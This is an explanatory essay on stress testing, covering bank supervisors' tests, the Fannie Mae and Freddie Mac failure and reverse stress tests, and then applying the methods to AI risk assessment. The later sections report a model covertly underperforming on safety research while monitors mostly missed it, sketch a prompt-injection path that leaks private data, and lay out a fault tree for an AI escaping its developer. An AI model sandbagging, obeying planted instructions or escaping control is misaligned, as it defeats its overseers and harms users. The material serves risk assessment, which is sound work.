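A stress test calculates, or tries out, what a severe scenario fixed in advance would do to a system. Analysts don't need to know how likely the scenario is, which is a great advantage when there is only one historical trajectory to learn from. But the result is conditional on the scenario, so if a test indicates that a bank would survive a deep recession and no deep recession comes, nobody learns whether the test was right.

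### From a scenario to a loss

A bank supervisor begins by choosing a scenario, such as a global recession, and turning it into shocks, which are numbers such as the fall in house prices each quarter. A response model then calculates what the bank would lose and earn under those shocks. Finally, the supervisor compares the result with the bank's capacity to absorb losses, which is mostly its shareholders' money. (The European Central Bank's 2026 exercise ran the other way, from a fixed loss back to its possible causes.)

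In 2026 the Federal Reserve tested 32 large banks against a scenario in which investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk, asset prices collapse, and households and businesses cut their spending. It translated this scenario into the shocks below, which differ somewhat from the 2025 shocks.

| Shock | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in economic output | 7.8% | 4.6% |
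| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Ten-year government bond yield | falls 3.3 points to 1.0% | falls 1.8 points to 2.3% |

The Federal Reserve reported in June that the banks' projected losses exceeded $708 billion, including about $200 billion on credit cards and $160 billion on business loans. Their combined capital ratio, which divides capital by assets and counts riskier assets more heavily, fell by only 1.6 percentage points, from 12.8 to 11.2 percent. Every bank stayed above the required minimum of 4.5 percent.

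The fall in the capital ratio is small because banks keep earning money in a recession. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12.8 billion of capital. It loses $6 billion on loans in the scenario but earns $4.4 billion from interest and fees, so its capital ratio falls from 12.8 to 11.2 percent. If the response model has overestimated that income by a quarter, the true fall is about 2.5 percentage points instead of 1.6, even if the model's loan-loss estimates are all correct.

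Projected loan losses were higher in the 2026 test than in 2025 and projected gains on bonds were smaller, but higher projected interest income more than made up for both. The Federal Reserve explains that its models project more interest income under stress when banks have recently earned more. A good year for banks therefore reduces the damage projected for the next recession, and a validator should check whether income held up that way in past recessions. The totals for the two years aren't fully comparable, since only 22 banks took the 2025 test.

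### The wrong scenario or the wrong response

In the presentation *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen of the Atlanta and Boston Federal Reserve Banks distinguish two ways a stress test can fail. Events may turn out worse than the scenario, or the response model may calculate the wrong losses for the events that happen.

An analyst can check the response model on its own by feeding it the conditions that actually occurred and comparing the losses it predicts with the real ones. Hausfather and colleagues did much the same for climate models when they corrected for forcing. The scenario was never a prediction, so the analyst checks instead whether it was severe enough and whether it put pressure on the system's weak points.

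In an example from the presentation, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated in August 2005 how much a pool of risky mortgages would lose under five paths for house prices. In the worst path, which they called "meltdown" and gave a probability of 5 percent, prices fell 5 percent a year for three years and the pool lost 17.1 percent. House prices actually fell about 10 percent a year, and by February 2009 JPMorgan was forecasting losses of 23.4 percent on a group of similar mortgages.

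The pools weren't identical, but Lehman's response model looks reasonable, since a fall twice as steep led to a somewhat larger loss. The problem was the scenarios. Weighting the five losses by Lehman's probabilities gives an expected loss of only 6 percent.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American mortgages from lenders or guarantee them for investors. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. Their stress test failed in both ways at once. Frame, Gerardi and Willen later examined each part of the test in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*.

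In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise the two companies and told it to set their capital requirements with a stress test. The companies had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of severe conditions. OFHEO took almost a decade to design the test. The test's response model estimated each loan's chance of default from factors such as its age, its size relative to the home's value, and the chance that the borrower owed more than the home was worth. The scenario used the path of house prices in Texas and three neighboring states from 1984 to 1993, after an oil bust.

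Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed the test easily. In a trial calculation for March 2002, OFHEO (2002) found that Fannie Mae had $6 billion more capital than it needed and that Freddie Mac had almost four times its requirement. In a paper that Fannie Mae published, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters in which the rule applied. The government took control of them on September 6, 2008, about two months after the last of those quarters, and eventually put in $187.5 billion.

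Frame and colleagues tested the response model by giving it the actual path of house prices and interest rates. They focused on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated the model's parameters from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them. From 2002 to 2006 the errors were fairly small, so a backtest in those years would have shown little cause for concern. Then defaults rose to four to five times the predicted level. In 2008 about 2.5 percent of the mortgages defaulted within two years, compared with the model's prediction of around 0.5 percent.

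The relationship between debt and default had changed. In data from before 2000, a borrower who had financed more than 90 percent of a home's price was about four times as likely to default as one who had financed less than 60 percent. In data from 2001 to 2008, the ratio was 16.

Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the model every quarter, using only the previous seven years of data. This alone cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. In another version, they added variables. Local unemployment and county-level house prices improved the forecasts most, while credit scores and the amount of paperwork behind a loan made little difference. This version predicted the rise in defaults, but from 2008 onward it predicted too many.

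The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11 percent from peak to trough in OFHEO's scenario and by almost 18 percent in reality. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for this, because a national fall of that size had no precedent in the data and a test that guarantees survival could cost more than it is worth. They do criticize the scenario for having prices rise by about 2 percent over the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are increasingly likely to default. By the time prices fell in the scenario, many borrowers had paid off part of their loans or refinanced.

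Running each version of the model with each path of prices showed when the test would have given a warning. The table shows when estimated losses would first have exceeded 0.45 percent of the loans, the minimum capital that the law required for guarantees.

| Response model | OFHEO's price scenario | Actual prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
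| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | Near the end of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 |

The original test gave its warning in the quarter when the companies failed. Either re-estimating the model or using the actual prices would have brought the warning forward by three quarters, but only re-estimation was possible at the time, because nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. Re-estimation would also have raised the estimated losses at the time of the takeover from 0.51 percent of the loans to 1.7 percent. With the model that had more variables, the estimate was 3.7 percent.

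Even a warning in late 2007 might have come too late to help much. The companies would have had to raise a lot of capital quickly or cut lending while house prices were falling, which Frame and colleagues think could have made the crisis worse.

### Loans that didn't exist yet

Frame and colleagues found that their best version of the test implied the companies could have survived the same housing bust two years earlier with no capital. Lending standards had slipped a little in the meantime, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

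The cause was that the test assumed the companies would take on no new business for ten years. It covered only the loans that they held or guaranteed on the day of the test. But more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, near the peak of house prices, so a test in early 2006 couldn't include most of them.

OFHEO had a reason for assuming no new business. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised against including it because any guess about future loans would be "inherently speculative". That was true, but leaving the loans out also meant guessing that they would add no risk. An analyst who can't forecast new business could at least run the test twice, once without it and once with a year of loans as risky as the worst recent ones, and report both results.

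The measure of capacity can also be wrong. In 2005 OFHEO made Fannie Mae correct its accounts. The corrected figures showed that its capital had been below the legal minimum in 2002 and 2003, and that in 2003 it had almost exactly equaled what the stress test required. The comfortable surplus Fannie Mae had reported for those years came partly from bad accounting, which a better scenario or response model would not have exposed.

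### Should supervisors publish the model?

The law required OFHEO to describe its test in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it. OFHEO published every equation and parameter, and any significant change would have required another formal rulemaking. Frame and colleagues suspect that this discouraged updates and turned the test into a compliance exercise. The companies could also see which risks the model missed, and take more of them.

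This explanation is plausible, but so is a political one. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year, so it might have left the model alone even if the model had been secret. Publication also had a benefit, since Frame and colleagues could diagnose the failure only because the equations were public. Outsiders at the time could read the equations too, but the companies didn't release the data on individual loans that would have shown how poor the predictions were.

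Banking associations sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, seeking more transparency in its stress test and a greater say in it. In October 2025, the Fed's Board voted 6–1 to propose publishing its models and scenarios every year and inviting comment on important changes, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025).

Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision, argued that banks should know the rules that apply to them and that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny". Another Board member said in a statement (Federal Reserve, 2025) that public feedback would improve the models and scenarios. Governor Michael Barr cast the dissenting vote. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that banks would game the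 test and that it would offer "illusory comfort". In an April 2025 statement, he had already pointed to OFHEO and warned that banks had an incentive to object to whatever raised their capital requirements.

In the first round of comments, the Federal Reserve received only five on the 2026 scenarios, according to its *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026). One commenter could not reproduce some of the published values from the documentation, which is the kind of problem that scrutiny should find. One called the severe scenario too severe and implausible. Nobody proposed a fundamentally different kind of scenario.

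The process also slowed the test. The Federal Reserve left its models largely unchanged in 2026 because they were out for comment. It also kept banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, so the 2026 results did not affect how much capital banks must hold. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), Barr called this the stagnation he had predicted. Bowman answered that waiting would let the Board correct any deficiencies in the models first. A one-year delay is much less serious than OFHEO's, but it has the same cause that Barr feared.

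The Board adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, again by 6 votes to 1. It will invite comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. From 2028, it will also average the last two results of each bank that takes the test in consecutive years when setting that bank's capital buffer. Bao Yilong, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the Federal Reserve expects the changes to make requirements about 50 percent less volatile from year to year, without materially changing their overall level.

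Averaging can do that by itself. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the results of three successive tests, the change in a bank's two-year average is

(x₂ + x₃)/2 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = (x₃ − x₁)/2

If the results vary independently around a steady level, the two-year average typically changes half as much from year to year as the individual test results do. But averaging also makes a real deterioration show up more slowly. A bank whose projected loss of capital jumps from 3 to 5 points would be judged on 4 points in the first year.

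Some of the dispute comes from treating models and scenarios alike. Outsiders can find errors in a published model, and a supervisor who corrects it every year avoids OFHEO's main mistake. A scenario has less to check, and banks can exploit it if they see it in time. The Federal Reserve proposed its 2026 scenario in October 2025 and measured the banks' starting positions at the end of December, so in principle a bank could have spent two months selling the assets it knew would do badly under it. The 2025 proposal would move the starting date to September 30, which would remove this opportunity if the Fed publishes the scenario after that date.

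GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes a supervisor who argues that regular examinations can guard against banks gaming the model. The argument is easier to accept if supervisors publish what they find. If banks are gaming the model, their holdings of assets whose risk it understates should grow faster than the rest, and anyone with the data could check this.

### Banks that passed and then failed

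European supervisors found out within months that they had chosen their scenarios badly. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks and failed seven. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed, but four months later Ireland accepted a rescue package of €85 billion, largely because of losses at its banks. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a new test with a projected capital ratio of 10.4 percent, against a pass mark of 5 percent, but it needed a government rescue by October.

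Neither scenario included a European government failing to repay its debts, although investors were already worried about Greece. Dexia also relied heavily on short-term borrowing, and it ran out of cash when lenders stopped renewing its loans. The test measured capacity to absorb losses, and no capital ratio would have revealed this problem.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after interest rates rose from near zero to more than 4.5 percent in a year. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. When it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. The bank was not yet required to take the Federal Reserve's stress test, but the test's main scenario at the time was a recession with low interest rates, so it would probably not have revealed the problem.

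Long-term rates fall in the 2025 and 2026 scenarios too. If a bond's price rises by 6 percent for every percentage point that rates fall, a 1.8-point fall raises its value by about 11 percent. A bank with too many such bonds would therefore look safer in the test. Making the recession deeper wouldn't expose this risk, because the bonds lose value when rates rise. A validator should check whether each large holding loses money in at least one scenario.

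These failures are clear evidence because the banks passed and then collapsed. Survival is harder to interpret. In April 2020 US unemployment rose to nearly 15 percent, well above the 10 percent in the Federal Reserve's scenarios, and the large banks survived, but this does not necessarily make the test a success.

But the government sent money to households, raised unemployment benefits and lent to businesses on terms that often turned the loans into grants. Lenders let borrowers postpone their mortgage payments, and the Federal Reserve supported the bond markets. House prices rose, and fewer people fell behind on their credit cards. The banks didn't face the losses in the scenario, so we can't tell from 2020 whether they would have survived them.

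The year 2020 doesn't test the response model well either. A model that predicts defaults from unemployment would have predicted far too many, because people who lost their jobs often kept their incomes. It could still be right about a recession without government support. To learn more, its builders would have to add household income and government support to the model and check whether it then predicts 2020's defaults correctly, though they would have only one such year to check against.

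### AI evaluations as stress tests

Bank supervisors have to calculate the effects of a recession, but testers of AI systems can often create severe conditions and observe the results. In a capability evaluation, they give a system dangerous or difficult tasks and measure how many it completes. On a cyber range, the scenario is a simulated network with specific defenses. The shock is the AI system's attack on that network, and the testers observe how far it gets.

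The main advantage of testing on a range is that the result doesn't depend on a response model. If the system takes over the network, that proves it can take over that particular network. Predicting what would happen outside the range, including how real companies would react, still requires a response model.

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over the range's simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened and the testers had planted no way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No AI system had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

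The conditions favored the attacker. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The models therefore solved a somewhat easier scenario than planned, and the testers would have to repeat the test without the error to learn how much easier. The institute nevertheless says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", its label for the most dangerous level of hacking ability.

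This seems reasonable, because the rating concerns what the models can do. Someone estimating the yearly damage from cyberattacks would need to know much more. The test left out safeguards and defenders, so success is less likely in the real world than on the range, but many real networks are also less hardened than the one tested.

### How much did the testers draw out?

Like OFHEO's mild price scenario, a test that finds no dangerous ability may have been too easy on the system, a problem testers call under-elicitation. The testers may have written poor instructions, left out useful tools, or stopped the system before it finished. A more patient attacker could then get more out of the same system.

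If doubling the time and computing power still raises the success rate, testers haven't found the system's limit. They can also give the system hints at the point where it got stuck. A system that finishes the attack after one small hint is much closer to succeeding alone than one that fails even with several, although both would score zero without help.

The number of attempts also matters. If a system succeeds once in 20 attempts on average, it has a 60 percent chance of failing ten times in a row, so a ten-run test will probably find nothing. Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent, at the 95 percent level, with a success rate as high as 26 percent. If each attempt costs $168 and the attacker can keep trying, a system that succeeds once in 20 attempts costs about $3,400 per success on average, which is cheap for an attacker hoping for a large ransom.

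Test awareness is harder to deal with. A bank that knows the scenario can rearrange its assets, and an AI system that recognizes a test can change its behavior. If the system acts more cautiously or hides what it can do, repeating the test may only repeat the misleading result. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that one of the company's models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. Evaluators can no longer assume that a model is making its full effort, although the finding doesn't show that models underperform on hacking tests.

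One check is to train the system further on similar tasks, rewarding success. If its score jumps after very little training, it may have had the ability all along. Testers can also give it the same task under two descriptions, one that looks like an evaluation and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare its performance. A gap would be evidence that the description affects performance. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the system may have recognized both as tests.

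### Adding defenders

Real companies have people and software that watch for intruders and can cut off a machine, reset passwords or shut down part of the network. A range without defenders measures whether an attack is possible, but not whether it would go unnoticed long enough to succeed.

Even a small chance of detection at each step can greatly reduce the share of attacks that go unnoticed. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing each one. If the chances are independent, 36 percent of attacks go unnoticed. With a 10 percent chance per step, only 12 percent do. Repeated attempts also become less attractive, since every failure may alert the defenders. The $3,400 calculation assumed that the attacker could keep trying.

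A more realistic range would have a defending team that has its normal work to do and doesn't know when an attack will begin. Testers should record whether the attack succeeded, when the team first noticed something, and how it responded. They should also vary the defenders, because a result against one excellent team would be weak evidence of how a hospital with two overworked technicians would do. Defenders with AI tools may do better than either.

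The range will still represent the defenses and AI systems of one moment, so the test makes the no-new-business assumption again. Companies may connect a system to new tools after release, users may find better ways to direct it, and a stronger system may arrive within months. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the range gave no evidence about how GPT-6 Astra would perform, just as a test of mortgages from 2005 gave little evidence about those from 2007.

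### What a pass and a fail establish

For an AI system, a fail means that it did the dangerous thing the test was designed to detect, and a pass means that it didn't. A fail is the stronger result because one successful attack proves that the system can carry out that attack under those conditions, even if it passes later tests. Testers need only rule out mistakes such as leaked passwords or extra access. A single success doesn't show how often the attack would succeed. Even ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74 percent, and differences between the test environment and the real world may matter more than this margin.

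A pass shows that the system did not succeed with the help, time and number of attempts that the testers gave it. To treat this as evidence that the system *can't* succeed, someone has to show that the testers tried at least as hard as a capable attacker would, and that the system performed as well as it could. The argument is more convincing if the system fell far short than if it failed at the last step. Developers should repeat the test when they change the system or when testers find a better way to use it, because the earlier result may no longer hold.

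For banks, a pass or a fail is calculated from a model, so a fail doesn't prove that a bank is weak. The model may be too pessimistic. A pass means only that the bank's capital would be enough if the scenario happened, the response model were right and the accounts were accurate. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed for six years even though not all of these conditions held.

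## Working backwards from a bad outcome

An ordinary stress test can miss the real danger because analysts have to choose the scenario first. In a reverse stress test, they start from a failure and search for scenarios that would cause it. They then rank those scenarios by plausibility and ask what would prevent each one.

Suppose analysts at Silicon Valley Bank had started in 2021 from the failure "customers ask for more money than we can pay out". Customers would do that if they doubted the bank could repay them, which they would if it revealed a large loss. A sharp rise in interest rates would cause such a loss on its long-term bonds. Each step suggests a remedy, such as buying bonds that mature sooner or arranging emergency loans in advance. This reasoning is easy to write with hindsight, but the analysts would only have had to notice that a sharp rise in rates would be enough to cause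 the failure, without predicting that rates would rise.

### How bank supervisors adopted the method

*Containing Systemic Risk*, published in August 2008 by the industry group CRMPG III, gives an early description of this method. A firm would assume that it had lost many billions of dollars in a short time, then use its actual holdings to work out how the loss could have happened. The group pointed out that managers can dismiss an ordinary stress test by calling its scenario unrealistic. It also expected any very large loss to involve trouble spreading between firms, which ordinary tests usually left out.

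The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* recommended the method in May 2009. It gives the example of a bank with many complex securities built from pools of loans. The bank could have asked what would cause widespread losses on them, and whether its protection against those losses would still work in those conditions. Some banks had bought protection from specialist insurers whose own finances deteriorated just as the banks needed them to pay. Before the crisis, most senior managers saw little value in such an exercise because losses like these seemed so unlikely.

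Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) made reverse stress tests compulsory for banks and insurers from December 14, 2010. The rule's text in the PRA Rulebook requires a firm to "test its business plan to failure". *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, a trade press report on the original proposal, describes the regulator's complaint that firms' tests ignored many correlations between their risks. Some managers had also felt no need to prepare for a severe crisis because they expected the authorities to step in.

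The FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), a set of answers to firms' questions, explained that a business can fail before it runs out of capital, for example when other firms refuse to trade with it. A scenario counted only if the firm would still fail after using every remedy it had. Firms were to start with many scenarios, narrow them down to the most plausible, and then strengthen their remedies until those scenarios were no longer fatal. Supervisors might also compare the submissions to look for an event that would bring down several firms at once, such as the collapse of a shared service provider.

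### Finding the most plausible failure

If analysts have a model of losses, they can search it by computer. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, look for the most probable scenario that pushes a bank's capital below a set limit. The simplest case has an exact solution. Suppose the loss is a weighted sum of risk factors, such as a fall in house prices and a rise in unemployment:

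loss = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …

Each x measures how far a factor has moved from its expected value. If the factors follow a joint normal distribution, the most plausible scenario with a loss of L is

x* = L Σa / (aᵀΣa)

and its distance from expected conditions, in standard deviations, is

d = L / √(aᵀΣa)

Here a is the list of weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each factor varies and how the factors move together. The formula for x* comes from minimizing xᵀΣ⁻¹x among all scenarios that lose exactly L, because the normal density is highest where xᵀΣ⁻¹x is smallest. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) uses the square root of this quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, to measure how plausible a scenario is. The distance accounts for correlation, so two factors rising together is less surprising if they usually do.

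Suppose the bank's loss depends on two factors with weights of 2 and 1, each with a variance of 1, and the bank fails if it loses 8. If the correlation between the factors is ρ, the variance of the loss is 2² + 1² + 2 × 2 × 1 × ρ, or 5 + 4ρ.

| | Correlation of 0.5 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the loss | 7 | 5 |
| Most plausible failure (x₁, x₂) | 2.9, 2.3 | 3.2, 1.6 |
| Distance in standard deviations | 3.0 | 3.6 |
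| Chance of losing 8 or more | 1 in 800 | 1 in 5,800 |

An analyst who wrongly assumed the factors were independent would understate the chance of failure about sevenfold and prepare for a scenario in which the second factor moved too little.

Such errors carry over into the search because, as *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence* (2026) explains, it selects the failures that are most likely under the original model of the risk factors. Correlations are an especially unreliable input. The Basel Committee warned after the 2008 crisis that the statistical relationships used to estimate such probabilities tend to break down under stress.

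An error in the shape of the tail affects the scenario less than its probability. If the factors follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the bell curve, the chance of failure is about five times higher with everything else unchanged. But the most plausible failure still has the factors at 2.9 and 2.3, because plausibility falls with the same distance under both distributions. This is a good reason to pay more attention to the scenarios than to their probabilities.

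Readers can also mistake a scenario's plausibility score for the chance of a loss at least as large. Hurlin and colleagues define the score as the chance of any scenario at least as far from normal, in any direction. With a correlation of 0.5, the score here is about 1 percent, eight times the chance of losing 8 or more.

The most plausible failure also isn't much more likely than some others. Movements of 2.5 and 3 lose exactly 8 too, and they are about 55 percent as likely under the model. Other failures may look completely different. A bank might fail if interest rates rose by 3 standard deviations or fell by 3.1, and a search for only the most plausible failure would report only the rise. *Modality for Scenario Analysis and Maximum Likelihood Allocation* (2020) makes the general point that several distinct scenarios can be both severe and plausible. Hurlin and colleagues therefore start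 the search from many different points and keep every failure that is nearly as likely as the most likely one.

### The ECB's 2026 exercise

The European Central Bank (ECB) ran a reverse stress test of 110 banks in 2026. The banks had to assume that their main capital ratio had fallen by 3 percentage points and design a geopolitical scenario that would cause that fall. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) gives the results.

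The ECB based the target on past crises. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, the median fall in capital was about 225 to 250 basis points in years when a banking sector in the European Union lost capital. The target of 300 basis points was harsher than a typical bad year, though not necessarily harsher than the worst ones. It was a minimum, and about a fifth of the banks chose a larger loss. Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide new support.

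A formula can misstate even a simple target. Hurlin and colleagues wrote their framework with the ECB's exercise in mind, but their main threshold multiplies a bank's starting capital ratio by 0.97. A ratio of 15 percent therefore falls to 14.55 percent, a drop of 45 basis points instead of 300. A validator should check the definition of failure before checking the search.

The most common triggers in the banks' scenarios were military conflict, disrupted supply chains, sanctions, a loss of economic confidence, political instability and cyberattacks. About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the United States, or tensions over Taiwan. Interest rates rose in some scenarios and fell in others, so no common scenario could have covered both.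 The ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to its own business, not the most likely one, so the list doesn't show which crises bankers expected.

The banks' scenarios also differed greatly in severity. A bank that needs an implausibly severe scenario to lose 3 points of capital may be safe, or, as the ECB notes, the bank's model may react too weakly to bad news. In the two-factor example, suppose the true weights are 4 and 2, twice those in the model. Failure is then 1.5 standard deviations away rather than the 3.0 the model calculates, and its probability is about 6.5 percent rather than 1 in 800. To distinguish a safe bank from a model that reacts too weakly, a supervisor could run the bank's scenario through another model or check the bank's own model against losses in past recessions.

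The ECB also asked the banks how they would rescue themselves. Many of them had the same plans.

| Planned action | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Suspend or cut dividends | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
| Tighten lending standards | 47% |
| Sell portfolios of loans or other assets | 40% |
| Raise new capital | 22% |

If all 44 banks (40 percent) tried to sell loans in the same crisis, prices would fall and each would raise less than it had planned. Banks that stopped lending could also deepen the recession that was causing their losses. The banks had assumed different crises, so not every crisis would make them all act at once, but a severe one would probably affect many of them together. No bank could have discovered this problem from its own test, because each plan looked reasonable in isolation.

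The ECB found other inconsistencies by comparing the parts of each submission. Some banks assumed a large loss of capital but hardly any trouble raising cash, although the two have usually gone together in past crises. In some cases, projected loan losses fell when they should have risen. Some banks also expected to keep expanding in a downturn. These checks are useful because a reviewer can make them without waiting for a crisis.

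### Checking the list of scenarios

Reviewers can check the arithmetic of each scenario, but it is harder to tell whether the search has missed an important one. One approach is to have two teams work separately and compare their lists. Suppose the first team finds 20 paths to a failure, the second finds 15, and 10 of these are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's paths. If it has also found half of all the paths there are, the total is

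20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have listed 25 different paths between them, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way.

The estimate is usually too low, because some paths are easier to think of than others and both teams will find the obvious ones. If there were another 20 paths that neither team could have imagined, the calculation would still give 30. The teams also need to be independent. If they read the same reports, or asked the same language model for ideas, their lists would overlap more and the estimate would be falsely reassuring.

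Reviewers can also test a team on past failures. They might describe Silicon Valley Bank's holdings at the end of 2021 without naming the bank, and see whether the team works out that rising interest rates could ruin it. A team that recognizes the case proves little by solving it, so obscure or unpublished cases are better. Success on past cases also doesn't show that the team can find a kind of failure that has never happened.

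The third check is to compare later events with the list. Fighting broke out in the Gulf in late February 2026, after most banks had chosen their scenarios for the ECB. The consultancy KPMG (2026) observes that the banks' focus on energy prices then looked prescient. But the conflict also did damage in ways the banks had not listed. It disrupted supplies of helium, urea and synthetic polymers, and few banks had enough data to model which of their borrowers would suffer.

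This comparison is fair only if the list is dated and reasonably specific. A bank that wrote "military conflict" would be right about almost any war. Analysts should also keep the scenarios they rejected, although the FSA did not require this. Then, if a later event isn't on the list, they can tell whether the search missed it or the ranking wrongly excluded it.

### Tracing an AI catastrophe back to its causes

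The same method can help with AI disasters that have never happened. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) recommends tracing risks in both directions. Assessors work forward from an AI system's knowledge, capabilities and access, and backward from harms to what would make them possible. For example, the paper traces mass manipulation of society back to advanced psychological modeling, and that back to sophisticated reasoning combined with knowledge of human behavior. Comparing the two sets of paths helps assessors find what the forward analysis missed.

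Their paths have six elements, as one of their examples shows. An AI system can take in outside documents (the source). An attacker could plant a document with hidden instructions (the first hazard), which the system then processes (an intermediate step). The instructions take effect when the system recalls the document during routine work (the mechanism that spreads the risk), and the system sends private data to the attacker (the final hazard). This harms people's privacy and security (the area affected). An assessor would start from the leaked data, ask what could make the system send it, and eventually ask who can add documents.

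For loss of control, assessors first need an outcome precise enough that people could agree on whether it had happened. Suppose they choose "an AI system runs for a month on computers that its developer cannot shut down", because "AI escapes human control" is too vague. They can then work backwards as follows.

| What must happen | Capability | Access | Safeguard that must fail | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
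| The system keeps running for a month | Obtaining computing power and avoiding detection | Money or stolen accounts | Cloud companies' checks on customers | An AI agent rents servers without permission |
| A copy starts on outside computers | Setting up a large AI model | Enough suitable chips | Monitoring for unusual workloads | AI systems complete this task in tests |
| The copy leaves the developer | Hacking, or persuading staff to help | A route to the stored weights | Access controls and limits on outgoing data | Attempts to reach the weights |
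| The system tries to leave | Planning over many steps and hiding the plan | Freedom to act without approval | Training and oversight | Attempts to leave a test environment |

The table is a fault tree in which every row must occur, and the last column gives the developer something to monitor. An assessor can also use the table to check whether each row is necessary. The last row isn't, because a thief could steal the weights and run the system deliberately. An assessor who began with the AI system's goals could easily overlook that path. Both paths need outside computing power, so checks by cloud companies might block either one, but training the system not to escape wouldn't stop a thief.

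A regulator could also copy the ECB and give every developer the same outcome to work backwards from. If most of them planned to rely on the same cloud company to shut down an escaped system, the regulator would learn about a shared weakness that no developer could see alone.

Analysts can run numerical risk models backwards too. Suppose a model of cyberattacks has 1,000 attackers who each make ten attempts a year, with a 1 percent success rate and $1 million in damage per success. The expected damage is $100 million a year. The analysts then ask what would raise it to $100 billion. Even if every attempt succeeded, the damage would be only $10 billion, so the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, or the damage per success would also have to be ten times higher. The catastrophe may really be that remote, or the model may lack a path to it, such as an attack on one piece of software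 that thousands of companies use. As with the banks, a scenario that looks absurdly severe is a reason to examine the model.

### Why the method needs no probability

Analysts can rank paths to a failure without knowing how likely the failure is. For any scenario that leads to failure,

P(scenario, given failure) = P(scenario) / P(failure)

The probability of failure is the same for every scenario, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The analysts only need to judge which of two scenarios is more likely, and the FSA accepted such a ranking instead of probabilities.

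The ranking depends on how the analysts divide up the scenarios. "A cyberattack" is always at least as likely as "a cyberattack on a cloud company", so they should describe all the scenarios in similar detail. A ranking also doesn't show whether the top-ranked scenario has a one in ten or a one in a million chance of happening. A developer doesn't need that probability before making a cheap fix, but may need at least a rough estimate before delaying a product for a year. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of likelihood for such estimates, because an exact figure for an unprecedented event would suggest more precision than anyone has.

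### Why the list is never known to be complete

Some industry representatives raised the problem of completeness early on. According to the EBA, the European Union's banking authority, they questioned the usefulness of reverse stress tests because so many combinations of events could threaten a bank. Thirty events, each of which may or may not happen, give about a billion combinations. A computer can search many of these, but only for events that someone has put into the model.

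For AI, the events themselves are uncertain. Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impractical to list every possible harm, and call their own detailed list of hazards illustrative. To find more, they suggest raising one feature of an AI system at a time to the highest plausible level, keeping the others fixed, and asking what new harms become possible. This may uncover paths nobody had considered, but it has no clear stopping point. Jackson and colleagues report that no objective criteria establish when a set of scenarios is sufficient, and that loss of control is especially hard to map because it has no historical analogues.

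Unlike a bank's risks, a capable AI system that is trying to reach a goal might search for gaps in the defenses. Even if the assessors block every path on their list, the system could find one they missed. This is a reason to put some of the effort into safeguards that work whatever the path. Offline backups, for example, help a hospital recover its records whether the attacker got in through a stolen password, a software flaw or a method nobody had thought of.

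## Building scenarios and scoring them afterwards

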